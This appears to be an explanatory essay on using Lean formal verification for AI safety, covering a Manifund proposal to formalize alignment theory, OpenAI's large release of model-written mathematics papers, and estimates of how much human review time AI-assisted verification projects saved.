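*UK AI Security Institute Alignment Conference* (Irving, 2025) is a message inviting Lean users to a conference connected with the institute's £15 million Alignment Project. In it, Geoffrey Irving of UK AISI named two ways verification could help AI safety: hardening the software that safety work depends on, and formalizing mathematical results about safety. Signal, SymCrypt and WireGuard belong to the first kind, and finished examples of the second are much harder to find.

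The proposal on Manifund gives an idea of the cost. The applicant, a mathematician with some experience of Lean, wanted to formalize work by researchers such as John Wentworth and Vanessa Kosoy, along with older ideas such as logical induction, a theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has proved yet. Each topic would have human-written statements, AI-written proofs, and a short article with only the definitions and theorems.

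The smallest version would cost $7,000 for two months. Of the $3,500 per month, $3,000 would pay the applicant's salary and $200 would pay for AI. By late July 2026, nobody had offered any money.

The applicant acknowledges the plan's main weakness, which is that theoretical AI safety lacks good definitions and conjectures more than it lacks proofs. A large supply of cheap proofs doesn't remove that obstacle, but it might help indirectly by letting researchers apply the lemma test for specifications to a whole theory. A researcher who proposes a definition could find out within days whether the expected theorems follow from it.

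This division of work seems practical. *Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss* (2026), a mathematics paper, used a similar one. AI agents from two companies found the constructions and proofs, drafted the text, wrote the Lean code and reviewed one another's work. The author chose the questions, read and edited the main text, and checked the main Lean definitions and statements. The Lean code assumes some results from earlier papers without proving them. An alignment theorem that builds on a chain of informal papers would have the same gap, and readers would need to see those assumptions listed next to the theorem.

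### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

In October 2026, OpenAI released mathematics papers that a model had produced faster than people could read them. According to Wang and colleagues, the papers cover number theory, geometry, analysis and theoretical computer science, and one reports a proof of a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, with Lean code.

Most of the papers seem to have come without a formal check. Kevin Buzzard's blog gives a count of 290 results with Lean code. If each of those results has its own paper, the other 432 papers, or 60%, had no Lean code. The code states the main theorem for about 252 of the results, or 35% of the release.

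Suppose an expert needs one day to judge an informal paper and one hour to confirm that a short Lean statement matches the claim. Both numbers are invented, and a day is optimistic for research mathematics. The 432 papers without code would take nearly two years of working days, and the 252 with matching code would take between six and seven weeks. Lean code therefore saves a great deal of reading but does not eliminate it.

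Lean can't rank the results by importance either. A model can prove any number of correct theorems that nobody needs, and each one takes up people's reading time. The Manifund applicant warns that having Lean in a pipeline "does not protect you from slop". At least part of OpenAI's release does matter to experts, because it settled several conjectures on Bloom's list. Fixing such a list in advance is probably the best protection against trivial results, but alignment theory has few agreed lists. Without one, a model could prove many theorems about a definition of honesty that no researcher wants to use.

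### Where people's time goes

Several teams have estimated how long their work would have taken without AI. Lean FRO (2026) reports that Ilya Sergey verified the borrow checker of Move, a blockchain programming language. A borrow checker is the part of a compiler that checks that a program uses references to data safely. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes formalizing a paper on a cryptographic protocol.

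| Project | Time with AI | Comparison without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Move borrow checker | 27 working days | 5 to 6 months |
| Succinct's protocol | 1 to 2 times as long as writing the paper | about 10 times as long |
| Signal | four weeks | years, for a team of experts |
| CompCert in Lean | about six weeks, one expert | three person-years for the first Rocq version |

The first two rows suggest that projects now take roughly a fifth of the time, or a little less. But the comparisons are guesses by people who had just finished successful projects. The last row also compares two different tasks, because the agents that ported CompCert had the complete Rocq proofs to work from.

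The work people did in that time varied less. Sergey left proof repair and routine cases to Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, but he had to supply new proof strategies himself, and the reasoning about function calls took two days. At Succinct, most of the human work went into statements and definitions, which people reviewed dozens of times. A theorem of a few lines is quick to review, but Succinct found that a full protocol can require auditing a thousand lines of Lean. The trusted part of the Signal project is about 26,000 lines long.

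Better models will probably find more of the proof strategies themselves. In the later CompCert project, the agents already found nearly all of them. How to reduce the amount people have to read is less clear. Hickey's certificates might help, as might reusing specifications that many people have already examined, as Microsoft does with the cryptographic standards.

That second option isn't available for most software. Signal, SymCrypt and CompCert all started with a detailed description of what the code should do, and WireGuard has a published protocol. Some advocates of formal methods warn that for much other open-source software, the requirements exist only in old emails, bug reports and maintainers' memories. A model can't translate requirements it isn't given, so before anyone can verify such a program, somebody has to find the maintainers and ask them what it is supposed to do.
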